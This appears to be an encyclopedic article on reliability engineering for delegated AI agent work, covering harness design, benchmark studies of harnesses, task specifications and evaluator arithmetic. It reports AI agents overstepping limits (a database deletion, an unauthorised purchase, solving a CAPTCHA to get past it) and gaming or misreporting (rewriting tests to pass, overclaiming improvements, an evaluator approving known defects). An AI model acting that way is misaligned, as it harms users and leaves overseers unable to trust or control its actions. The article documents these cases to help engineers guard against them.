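# Reliability engineering for work delegated to AI agents

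## What delegated AI work is and what reliability means

Reliability engineering for AI agents is the design of the software around a language model so that work handed to the model is done correctly, failures are contained, and the work can resume after an interruption. A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses actions, sees their results and repeats until it stops. The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent: the loop, prompts, tools, permissions and recovery code. A delegated task is work that a person hands to an agent without watching each step.

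Delegated tasks have become large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes company researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. The company's agents can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Someone who delegates a task of that size sees only the request and the result, and depends on the system for everything in between.

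### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop step by step for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness first builds a prompt containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which files and network connections the agent may use, the current directory and, at the end, the user's request. The harness sends this prompt to the model, which either replies to the user or requests a tool call by naming a tool and supplying the arguments. Here the model requests a shell command that prints the README.

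The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, appends the request and the output to the prompt, and calls the model again. With the file's text now in its prompt, the model can request an edit, and the harness makes the edit and returns the result in the same way. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, such as a note that it has added the diagram, instead of another tool call.

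So the model chooses each step and the harness does the rest. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* divides the work in nearly the same way, but says the harness also decides when the loop is done. In Bolin's account, the model normally ends the loop by requesting no more tools. A harness can still cut a run short by limiting the time or the amount of text.

Codex's requests to the model are stateless, meaning that each one carries the whole conversation so far and the server does not have to remember the previous one. Any information about the job that the model uses must therefore be in the prompt the harness sends. That prompt grows with every tool call, but the context window, which is the amount of text a model can process in one call, is fixed. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it replies to the user, enough to fill the window. Codex handles this through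 compaction, in which the harness replaces a conversation that has passed a set length with a shorter list of items that represents it, and work continues from there. The model can no longer use any detail that compaction leaves out, unless the harness has stored it elsewhere.

### What changes when nobody watches

A programmer who works with a coding assistant reads its suggestions before accepting them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that coding assistants have been widely adopted despite their imperfect reliability because of this human check. Without it, the agent's output is the final action. In their view, a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures can be good enough when a person checks the work, but not when the agent acts alone. Removing the reviewer also affects later steps in the same run, because a mistake that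 a person would have caught at the fifth step becomes part of the prompt for the sixth.

Long tasks can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the model. The loop is an ordinary program, and its process can crash, lose the machine it runs on or restart for a software update. A task that takes many hours, or waits overnight for someone's approval, may well outlast the process that started it. A new process can then continue only from what the old one saved.

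Delegated work also has external effects, which are changes outside the agent's own workspace, such as a payment, a message or a database write. The user can discard a bad edit to a README, but a refund is harder to reverse. A refund can also go wrong even when every decision was correct. If the connection drops after the request is sent but before the confirmation arrives, the harness has no record of whether the refund went through, and a second request may pay the customer twice. Rabanser and colleagues list simpler incidents. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database; its instructions forbade this but did not remove its ability to do it. OpenAI's Operator agent made an unauthorised purchase that bypassed the user's confirmation.

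### Capability and reliability

An agent's capability is what it can do, while its reliability is whether it does so every time in real use and what happens when it fails. The difference is easy to miss because the best-known measure of agents' progress tracks capability.

That measure is the time horizon, from the independent evaluation organisation METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed with a given probability. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In a simple form of such a curve,

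p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

In November 2026, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. In March 2025 it had been about an hour. This is very fast progress, but METR defines the horizon as the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, so an agent with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length.

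By the same formula, the agent would succeed 99 times in 100 on tasks of length h divided by 99^(1/b). With b set to 1 for easy arithmetic, a 27-hour horizon at 50% shrinks to about 16 minutes at 99%. Nobody has measured that figure, and there is good reason to distrust it. METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% but not at 99%, which would require many more tasks, all very short, and would be far more sensitive to a few broken ones. The shape of the curve is also in doubt for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. The 16-minute estimate falls within that range, so an operator who needs 99% reliability cannot calculate the task length from a published horizon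 and has to test for it.

The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can run unattended, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that software can check, and METR found that agents did worse on messier work. Results also vary by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own research, in which agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running trained models).

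### How errors compound over a long run

A long task consists of many steps, and a small error rate at each step can become a large one for the whole. Assume that every step succeeds with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single failed step ruins the task. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability p^n. For 100 steps at 99% each,

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

so the agent completes about 37% of its runs. At 500 steps the figure is below 1%. To complete 90% of 100-step runs, the agent could afford only about one failed step in 950.

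Real runs do not follow this formula closely, partly because an agent can sometimes recover from a failed step. ByteByteGo describes a typical bug fix in which the agent runs the tests, edits the code, runs the tests again, corrects a formatting error and tests once more. If an agent notices and repairs nine errors in ten, a 1% error rate per step falls to 0.1%, and the 100-step run succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 37%. Agents recover well from faults they can see. When Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made tools fail, most models kept nearly all of their accuracy. But an agent needs some sign of an error before it can repair it. A failed test or a timeout shows up in the next prompt, whereas a refund to the wrong customer returns the same confirmation as a refund to the right one.

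Errors are also correlated. An agent that misreads the request at the third step may carry out the remaining 97 steps competently but toward the wrong goal. Correlation concentrates errors in fewer runs, so the overall success rate can be much higher than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, an average error rate of 1% per step could come entirely from one run in a hundred that is wrong at every step, while the other 99 have no errors.

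METR's results show similar clustering from one task to another. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task were a coin toss, the agent would pass all six runs on fewer than 2% of them. Under METR's pattern, with coin tosses only for the tasks in the middle, it would pass all six on about 34%. Retrying helps much less than independence would suggest. Six coin tosses yield at least one success 98% of the time, but under the clustered pattern the figure is about 66%, because the agent always fails on a third of the tasks. An operator can therefore learn which tasks an agent handles dependably, but retrying will not produce a success on many of the others.

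### Four dimensions of reliability

An average success rate can be the same for an agent that always fails on one known type of request and for one that fails at random, and it counts a formatting slip and a deleted file equally. Rabanser and colleagues therefore drew four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill. Consistency means that repeated runs of the same task under the same conditions give the same outcome, by similar steps and at similar cost. Robustness means that performance holds up when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user phrases the request differently. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded. Bounded harm means that when the agent fails, the damage stays within what the operator can accept.

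They call the last of these "safety", in a deliberately narrow sense that excludes hostile attacks and whether a model has good values. The four are separate from capability, since a less capable agent can be dependable within a narrow range of work while a more capable one is erratic. The agents they tested often failed on a repeat run at tasks they had shown they could solve. Enough capability might make the distinction pointless, since an agent that never failed would also be consistent and robust, but these agents were well short of that.

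### What there is to design

These properties depend in large part on the system around the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) is the broadest review of the engineering involved. The monograph draws on 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records, along with benchmarks and cases from systems that Jarmak ran. Its central finding is that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system, and that a weakness in one layer can invalidate conclusions drawn in the next. Its main limit is that Jarmak wrote it alone, so its grading of the evidence rests on one person's judgement. The search was structured but not exhaustive. The monograph also covers only coding agents in large organisations, so it is unclear how far its advice applies to agents that handle refunds or correspondence.

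Builders have four things to design around the model: context, evaluation, state and authority. Context is what the harness gives the model at each call. Evaluation checks whether the work is right, and an agent's report that it has finished is a poor substitute. In a set of 1,750 runs that Jarmak describes, one model submitted work in every trial, but an external check accepted 44% of it. State is the record of what people asked for and approved, what the agent has done and what is still pending, kept where a crash or a compaction cannot erase it. Authority is what software outside the model allows the agent to read and do. These limits can cover less than they appear to. The Codex sandbox that Bolin describes confines only the built-in shell tool, so any tool that a user connects from another server has to enforce its own limits.

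## What better models take over and what engineers still have to build

Models improve every few months, and a part of the harness that is essential with one model can be useless with the next. Engineers therefore have to decide what to build and, later, what to remove. Some practitioners think most harness code compensates for weaknesses that the next model will not have. Others think delegated work depends on decisions and records that no model can supply, however capable.

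### The case for building little

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an account of the company's hosted agent service, observes that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do on its own, and that these assumptions become outdated. Lee (2026), in *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, goes furthest, predicting that the next models will take over the work of almost all of today's harness code.

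Lee supports this with recent history. In 2023 context windows were small, so teams built pipelines that cut documents into pieces, indexed them and retrieved the relevant ones. In 2024 models could not call tools reliably, so teams wrote fixed workflows instead. One was Open Deep Research, a program by the engineer Lance Martin that writes research reports. Its first version used one model call to divide a report into sections and parallel workers to write them. Once models could call tools, Martin rebuilt the program around agents. He kept the parallel writing, which had helped the weaker model but now limited the stronger one, because the sections did not fit together. The reports improved when he moved all the writing into one final step.

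Lee connects this to the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's argument that general methods using more computation have repeatedly overtaken methods that encode human ideas about how to solve a problem. Lee advises teams to treat harness code for a particular application as lasting about 90 days, and to ask how long each part would take to remove, because a part that takes a week to remove rather than an hour makes it harder to change course.

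Bowne-Anderson, in an essay republished by O'Reilly, gives another reason to avoid overengineering: most agents are simpler than the coding agents that dominate the discussion. When the women's health company Maven Clinic first opened its assistant to outside users, every initial conversation finished in a single turn, so compaction hardly mattered. The team worked instead on tool design, fixed replies to off-topic requests and handoffs to people. Bowne-Anderson suggests assessing how many actions an agent must coordinate and how much information it must carry, and adding infrastructure only after a real failure. Even useful additions may not last. The coding-agent company Amp Code shipped a separate planning mode, then removed it because models could by then follow a plain instruction to plan without editing. Nicolay Gerold of Amp Code calls this the Kirby effect, after a video-game character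 who swallows opponents and takes on their abilities.

Both writers want limits on agents. Lee asks for a short list of permitted tools, narrow credentials, approval for actions that change data, an audit log and a way to stop the agent. But Lee argues that a sufficiently capable agent will eventually find a way around any external restriction, so the lasting remedy is to train better behaviour into the model. If Lee is right, even safety limits will matter less over time.

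### The case that some of it stays

*From Using AI to Delegating Work to AI (Part 1)*, an essay on the programming blog Fatbobman, starts by observing that a user may be unwilling to delegate a job even when an agent can do it. A person has to specify why the work is worth doing, how far it should go and which actions are authorised, because a model cannot infer these from context. For example, two shops could give the same model the same complaint and reasonably want different refunds. The maker of a general-purpose model cannot settle such questions for all its customers in advance.

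The essay makes a similar argument about state and checking. Complex work eventually spans several contexts, and anything that exists only in the chat history has to be explained again in each new one. A second model can review the first one's work, but it may share the same unstated assumption. The essay concludes that if an ordinary tool can do a check reliably, the check should not depend on the model remembering to do it.

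This view draws on an older idea called Tesler's law, or the law of conservation of complexity, from Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who worked on user interfaces at Xerox and Apple. It holds that every application has some complexity that designers can move but cannot remove, so either the developer or the user has to deal with it. For example, if a harness keeps no record of which refunds went out, an employee has to look them up. The law is an adage, and nobody has measured a conserved quantity of complexity. It also gives no way to tell complexity that belongs to the job from complexity that a weak model added.

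The two views are mostly based on different examples. Lee writes about retrieval, planning and tool use, while the Fatbobman essay covers decisions and records. They can both be right about their own examples, but that doesn't settle how much of a working harness falls into each group.

### What Anthropic removed

The best-described case of a team removing parts of a harness comes from an engineer at Anthropic who was building complete applications with agents that ran for hours. The company's Sonnet 4.5 model tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it estimated to be the end of its context window. Compaction did not fix this, because the same agent carried on with a shortened history, so the harness had to clear the context completely and start a fresh agent from a written handoff. The later Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, so the engineer dropped these context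 resets and let one session run throughout with compaction.

The next harness used three agents. A planner expanded a one-sentence request into a specification, a generator built the application one feature at a time in stages called sprints, and an evaluator tested the result of each sprint. When asked for a program for making retro video games, the harness produced one with a playable game, whereas the game in a single agent's version ignored the player's input. But the harness cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent, so the engineer tried to simplify it.

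The engineer first cut the harness back radically and tried several new ideas at once. The results were worse than the original's, and the engineer could no longer tell which parts had mattered. The engineer then removed one component at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, and with that model the generator worked coherently for more than two hours after the engineer removed the sprints. The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator built applications with fewer features. The engineer also kept the evaluator but ran it only at the end, and it was worth using only on tasks the model could not do reliably alone.

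The evidence is one engineer's judgement of a few applications, with no repeated runs. The model also changed at about the time the sprints were removed, so the case does not show whether Opus 4.5 had needed them. It supports changing one thing at a time more than it supports any particular removal, because the failed attempt shows how little anyone learns from changing everything at once.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, applied the one-part-at-a-time method more systematically. They built a small harness, kept its loop fixed, and varied planning, tools and context management across four models and 176 settings. To compare weaker and stronger models, they included three from one family, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters. The planning component kept a written plan that the harness showed to the model on every turn. It raised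 the success rate of weaker models by keeping them going long enough to attempt an edit. With stronger models it hardly changed the success rate but lowered the cost, mainly by cutting redundant checks after an edit. Ready-made file tools helped models that were poor at shell commands, while the other models did as well at lower cost with only a shell. A team that removes the planner because success rates hold steady may therefore end up paying more.

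### Swapping the whole harness

Another approach is to keep the model fixed, swap the whole harness and compare the scores. An agent's results vary even between identical runs, so the comparison needs a control. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) used reruns of the same model in the same harness as the control. It tested seven models in three coding harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Two of the harnesses, Claude Code and OpenCode, give the model long instructions, specialised file tools and automatic compaction. The third, mini-SWE-agent, provides a shell and no context management.

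On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning them. Swapping the model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Liu and Han also tested Claude Code without its file-editing tools, without its shell, and in a release from a year earlier. In each case, Claude Opus 5 finished within one task of its usual score on the hardest 45.

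With some models, cost differed more between harnesses than success did. The most expensive harness cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash, and the extra spending produced no detectable gain.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a harder coding benchmark. Across 642 tasks, differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, while the choice of model explained 2.7% and the choice of harness 0.3%. Again, the harness mainly affected cost. The model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

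*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reported a much larger difference in token use. It tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. With the same model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points across harnesses, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source harness. That ratio is probably inflated. Goose's reported total comes to at most about 750 tokens per turn, fewer than mini-SWE-agent's instructions and tool descriptions alone take up in Liu and Han's study. The paper lists differences in how tokens were counted as a possible cause. On another set of tasks, *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured averages of 249,000 tokens per task for Goose and 331,000 for OpenCode, a ratio of only 1.3.

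The findings on failure are more useful to a builder. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck. OpenHands, the third harness, more often submitted wrong work or used up its turns, and OpenCode ran out of time. These patterns held with both models. Two harnesses with equal success rates can therefore give an operator different problems, because a wrong result that looks finished is harder to catch than a run that stops.

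### When a model and a harness do not fit

Small average differences can hide combinations of model and harness in which a strong model does badly. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested each of five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks, and added two harnesses made by the models' own vendors, for a total of 66 configurations. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in OpenHands but only 19 in PI, a minimal harness, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. A team choosing between the two models would therefore have picked Claude if it tested them in OpenHands and GPT if it tested them in PI.

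The records of individual runs explain some of this. PI sets no default time limit on shell commands, so a command that hangs never returns, and 34 runs on two of the benchmarks ended this way. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on more than half of its shell calls in PI. In one task, Kimi K3 sent an image editor a script that left the program waiting for input. In PI, the model received no further output before the run reached its 40-minute deadline. Kimi made the same mistake in another harness, openJiuwen, which stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model then worked out that its script lacked a quit command, found that the image was already finished, checked it and passed. The model was partly lucky that the image existed, but it could not have reacted without the timeout message.

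These results also bear on Lee's claim that models generally do best in their vendor's harness because the vendor trains them there. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of the three benchmarks, but Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra.

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gaps. The study crossed four harnesses with four main models on up to six benchmarks and ran every task four times. On 45 coding tasks, MiniMax M3 succeeded in 63% of runs in OpenCode and 31% in Codex CLI. On tasks that required planning over a long context, the same model succeeded in 21% of runs in OpenCode and 87% in Codex CLI. The study also recorded whether each run ended normally with a gradable result, right or wrong. On a benchmark of multi-day office workflows, an operator who monitored only crashes and timeouts would have chosen to run Kimi K2.7 in Codex CLI,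 where every run ended normally but the model scored 12 out of 100. In OpenCode, only 88% of its runs ended normally, but it scored 70.

In Harness-Bench, Yao and colleagues ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data or collecting application documents. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose. Part of the cause was that Qwen called tools that Goose does not offer. It made 69 such calls in 261 inspected runs, 68 of them to a file-reading tool. In Goose, models are supposed to read text files through the shell, and other models switched to doing so. Even when Qwen regained access to the files, it sometimes failed to produce the requested work.

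Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, measured the overall share of each factor. They ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, and split every average score into parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + rerun variation

A model's effect is the difference between its average over all harnesses and the overall mean, and a harness's effect is the difference between its average over all models and that same mean. The interaction is how much better or worse a particular pair does than those two effects predict. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model explained 58% of the variance, the harness 12%, the interaction 12% and reruns 18%. On questions about long patient histories, the harness and the interaction together explained 40% of the variance.

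On the two kinds of task for which answers were compared, harnesses differed mainly in how often the agent delivered an answer. The share of runs with an answer varied by up to 54 points between harnesses, while scores on questions that every harness had answered usually varied by 2 to 6 points.

A harness can also do harm through its instructions alone. In *It's Not the Capability*, Cho (2026) compared three prompts with six models on 24 small file tasks, for 432 runs. The light prompt added one line about the model's role to the task, while the strict one prescribed six stages of work, the permitted files and the criteria for success. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, passed 23 tasks with the light prompt and 16 with the strict one, and all eight failures under the strict prompt were answers in the wrong format. Qwen3.5-122B did best with the strict prompt, but the margin of 22 tasks to 21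 is too small to show that strictness helped. Results varied most for Qwen3.5:2B, a much smaller model, which passed no tasks with the light prompt, 14 with a prompt of intermediate detail and one with the strict prompt. Cho ran each task only once per model and prompt, so the smaller differences may be noise, and changed only the text of the harness.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of statistic. The harness explains 0.3% of the variance in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* and 12% in MedicalHarness, but the first figure is for individual passes and failures and the second is for averages over many tasks. Averaging removes the differences between tasks, which were the largest known source of variance in the first study, so everything else accounts for a larger share of what remains. The model explains nine times as much variance as the harness in one study and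 about five times as much in the other, so the studies are closer on this ratio than on the harness's share.

Noise accounts for more of it. Li et al. and Yao et al. counted one run per task, so a gap of a few points in their results may be noise. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a real difference of 13 points only about half the time. Even on 445 tasks, their three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but two of them were 3.4 points apart in the second. Noise cannot explain the gaps for MiniMax M3, which are based on four runs of every task.

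Stronger models usually depend less on the harness. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76), which is consistent with what Fan and colleagues found for planning. But a strong model can still fit a harness badly, as Claude Opus 5 did in PI. Partial-credit scores can also hide differences between harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score in Harness-Bench, and that score varied little between harnesses, but the share of tasks it fully completed differed by 9 points.

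The remaining differences depend on the task and on details of the interface. OpenCode was the best of seven harnesses for Qwen3.8-27B in Harness-Bench. On Liu and Han's larger coding set, it was the worst of three for the same model, trailing by 8 to 9 points. OpenCode did not continue a response that hit the output length limit. On that set, 34 of its attempts ended this way, and 33 of those failed. Where the studies overlap more closely, their results are similar. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in OpenCode solved 24% of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks and 22% of the 45 coding tasks that Zhang and colleagues used.

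So a capable model in a mature harness that suits it will probably gain only a few points from switching to another. When Yao and colleagues picked a harness for each model instead of using one for all of them, the share of new tasks completed in full rose by 2.5 to 2.7 points, and average scores hardly changed. The large gains come from finding and fixing specific mismatches, such as a missing timeout, an unfamiliar tool name or a response that breaks off, and these fixes take far less work than building a new architecture.

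These experiments provide little evidence on the second view, because they compare one complete harness with another and mostly score finished work in test environments, where a wrong payment loses no real money. Keeping perfect records and enforcing every limit would barely raise a harness's score on most of these benchmarks.

### A sorting test for components

A builder can sort the parts of a harness by asking which ones the system would still need if the model never made a mistake. The answer for each part depends on whether it supplies ability, information, memory of facts or permission.

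Some parts of a system supply ability, meaning skill at a step of the work such as planning, splitting up a job or writing shell commands. A better model can replace these parts. Examples include context resets, sprints and Amp's planning mode. Such parts are worth building when tests show that the current model needs them, and worth making easy to remove.

Information is what the model needs for a particular job and could not have learned in training, such as the customer's order, the company's refund policy or the fact that a command has hung. A better model needs less help to find and interpret information, but it cannot use what the harness never gives it. Kimi's failure in PI was of this kind. Information also includes the user's intent and the agreed definition of done. A model can draft these, but a person has to confirm that they match what was wanted.

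Memory of fact is the record of the work's state, meaning what someone approved, which requests went out and what came back. After a crash, even a flawless model needs this record to determine whether a refund went through. Larger context windows let a model process more of the record at once, but they do not preserve it. Anthropic's hosted service stores the session log as a lasting part of the system, outside the loop around the model. Its designers expect that loop to keep changing.

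Making an agent more capable does not determine what it is permitted to do, and can make it more dangerous when it acts without permission. Li and colleagues describe a task in which GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out. In three harnesses, the agent stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two of the runs ended there and scored zero. The third harness, openJiuwen, automatically sent a general message to continue. After a second such message, the agent installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the test and passed it. The benchmark gave it full marks, although many operators would have preferred the agent to wait.

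Lee's argument for training good behaviour into the model applies only partly here. Training can make an agent less likely to attempt a forbidden action or more likely to ask first, but the operator still decides whether a particular refund is allowed and may change that decision long after training ends. Anthropic's designers also had a practical reason for relying on a hard limit. Engineers who give an agent narrow credentials assume it cannot do much harm with them, and that assumption becomes less reliable as models improve. Anthropic's designers therefore keep the credentials where code the agent writes cannot reach them.

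Many parts supply more than one of these things, and a builder has to split them before deciding what to remove.

| Part of the harness | What it supplies | What a better model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Ability to keep working near the context limit | Makes them unnecessary once the weakness has gone |
| Planner | Ability to write a specification, and information about what the user wants | Can write the plan itself, but the user still settles the scope |
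| Command timeout | Information that a command has hung | May set its own limits, though a default still covers the calls where it forgets |
| Compaction | Ability to summarise, and memory of earlier work | Writes better summaries, but the full log has to stay |
| Record of payments sent | Memory of fact | Nothing |
| Approval gate for large refunds | Permission | Prepares clearer requests, but cannot approve them |

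The test also affects how a builder should read the results after removing a part. If the part supplied ability, removing it too early will usually lower the score or raise the cost. Removing a payment record or an approval gate may not change the score, because few test suites crash the process halfway through a refund or penalise unauthorised actions. An unchanged score is therefore a good reason to leave out the sprints, but not the approval gate.

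## Defining the task and checking the result

Most delegated work starts as an unwritten intention. *From Using AI to Delegating Work to AI (Part 1)* describes turning a rough idea into a goal, scope, exclusions and definition of done in conversation with a model. These decisions have to go into a written task, because the agent doing the work and the person or program checking it may never see that conversation.

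### The written task

Suppose a marketing manager asks an agent to "clean up the duplicates in the customer list before the catalogue goes out". The agent could merge records, delete them or only list them. It would also have to guess whether a couple with separate accounts at one address are duplicates. A version that the manager could hand over might read:

| Part | What the task says |
|---|---|
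| Purpose | Last year about 400 households received two catalogues. This year each household should get one. |
| Scope | Work on a copy of the customer table. Mark one active customer per household, and produce the mailing file for the printer. |
| Exclusions | Do not merge, delete or edit customer records. Do not send anything to customers or to the printer. |
| Conditions of completion | Every postal address with an active customer has exactly one marked record. Apart from the marks, the copy matches the original. The mailing file has one row per marked record and passes the printer's format check. |
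| Budget | Three hours and $30 of model use, including corrections. |
| Return to a person | Ask about any building where more than four customers share an address with no flat number. If the budget runs out, hand over what is finished with a list of what is left. |

Writing down the purpose changed the task. The manager wanted to stop wasting catalogues, so the agent doesn't need to change the accounts, and a couple with two accounts is no longer a problem. The last two rows keep the agent from spending the whole run on a few difficult addresses or guessing at them without telling anyone.

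How much to write depends on what the agent would get wrong by guessing. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models the human effort in a task as

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) · E

where E is the number of decisions in the task and ν is the share of them that the agent cannot predict from what it already knows. The other terms are the effort per decision of verifying the work, correcting it and dividing it up. A better agent lowers these numbers, but as long as any of them is above zero, a task twice as long takes twice the human effort. Liang acknowledges that this proportionality is largely built into the assumptions. The formula is still a useful guide to where people can save time. Automatic checks can bring c_v close to zero, whereas only the manager can supply a decision counted in ν, such as whether a couple is one household.

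Software should therefore be able to test as many of the conditions as possible. Jarmak rejects "works correctly" as a criterion on its own and requires each criterion to specify a command to run and the expected outcome. Jarmak's sample contract for a code change includes a verification command that must report success within 12 minutes, without network access. It also requires a test report and a built package, both non-empty.

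The files matter because a test program can report success after finding no tests to run. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) found a similar fault in the materials of an earlier study. One set of tests defined its checks but never ran them, so 252 programs labelled as buggy passed. When Farrag made the checks run, none of those programs passed.

The agent must also be unable to change the checks. *Loop Engineering* (Gibbs, 2026) describes an agent that alters a program's behaviour and then updates hundreds of tests to match. A pass may then show only that the tests agree with the code. Gibbs proposes keeping the checks and their expected results outside the agent's control. Jarmak adds that a verdict applies only to the exact version checked, so any later edit needs a new check. If a check cannot start, the work should wait, and the failure should not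 count against the agent.

### Anthropic's evaluator

An agent's assessment of its own work is a poor check. The Anthropic engineer who built the planner, generator and evaluator harness found that agents confidently praised work that a person could see was mediocre. This was worst in visual design, where no test gives a definite answer. Jarmak describes an experiment by Park and Choi in which an agent claimed an improvement after each of 54 rounds of revision, although 56% of the rounds brought no gain or made the result worse. A system that relied on the agent's verdict accepted every revision and ended 19% below the best result it had reached.

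Anthropic's harness used a separate agent to judge the work. The planner's specification for the retro game maker had 16 features over ten sprints. The engineer had told the planner to avoid detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in them would affect everything the generator built.

Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal. They exchanged files until they agreed on what counted as done, and the generator wrote no code before then. The agreement for the third sprint, which covered the game's level editor, had 27 criteria.

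After the generator built the feature, the evaluator opened the running application through Playwright, a tool that lets software operate a web browser, and clicked through it as a user would. It also tested the server's interfaces and the state of the database. It then graded the sprint on feature depth, functionality, appearance and code quality. The engineer had set a strict minimum for each criterion, and a sprint that missed any of them failed. When a sprint failed, the generator received a detailed account of what had gone wrong and tried again.

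Separating the two roles did not make the evaluator strict. In early runs it found real defects, dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work anyway. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The engineer read its logs for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, and the grading became reasonable only after several rounds of this. Even then, the evaluator missed some bugs in deeply nested features. But making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

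One harness that used an evaluator to check a generator's work cost over 20 times as much as a single agent. The evaluator was worth its cost only when the work was near the limit of what the generator could build alone. For Opus 4.5, all of the work was near that limit, but for Opus 4.6 only the hardest parts were. When Opus 4.6 built a music program in about four hours for $124, the evaluator reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound.

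No person approved the 27 criteria. If the planner had misunderstood the request, both agents would have followed the wrong agreement. An operator can guard against this by reading the agreement before work starts, which takes far less time than reviewing the finished application.

### The arithmetic of a checker

Suppose an agent gets 80% of its results right, and a check passes 95% of the correct results and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 results, 76 correct and 4 wrong ones pass. The share of accepted results that are correct is

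(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.76 / 0.80 = 95%

The check has cut the error rate from 20% to 5%, but it rejected 4 correct results along with 16 wrong ones. Rejecting correct results matters most when there is no second attempt. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed a coding agent that solved 32.5% of its tasks in one attempt. Filtering its work through a model reviewer lowered the figure to 25.1%, because the reviewer also rejected correct work.

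The same arithmetic explains why Anthropic's evaluator became less useful as the model improved. If the agent is right 98% of the time, the check catches 16 wrong results in every 1,000 but also rejects 49 correct ones, so about three in four rejections are false alarms.

A builder might hope to do better by sending rejected work back until the check accepts it. Iyengar gives the chance of ending with a correct accepted result after up to N independent attempts as

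S_N = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. Here a is 0.76 and s is 0.80. One attempt gives 76%, two give 91% and three give 94%, but no number of attempts can take the figure above a/s, which is 95%. Retrying fills the gaps left by rejected work with more results from the same mixture. Wrong accepted results grow in proportion, from 4% of tasks to 5%.

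That calculation assumes every task is equally hard, but METR's results showed that agents tend to succeed repeatedly on some tasks and fail repeatedly on others. In the extreme case, an agent is always right on 80% of tasks and always wrong on the rest. The correct results then pass almost immediately, and most retries produce another wrong result that the check might accept.

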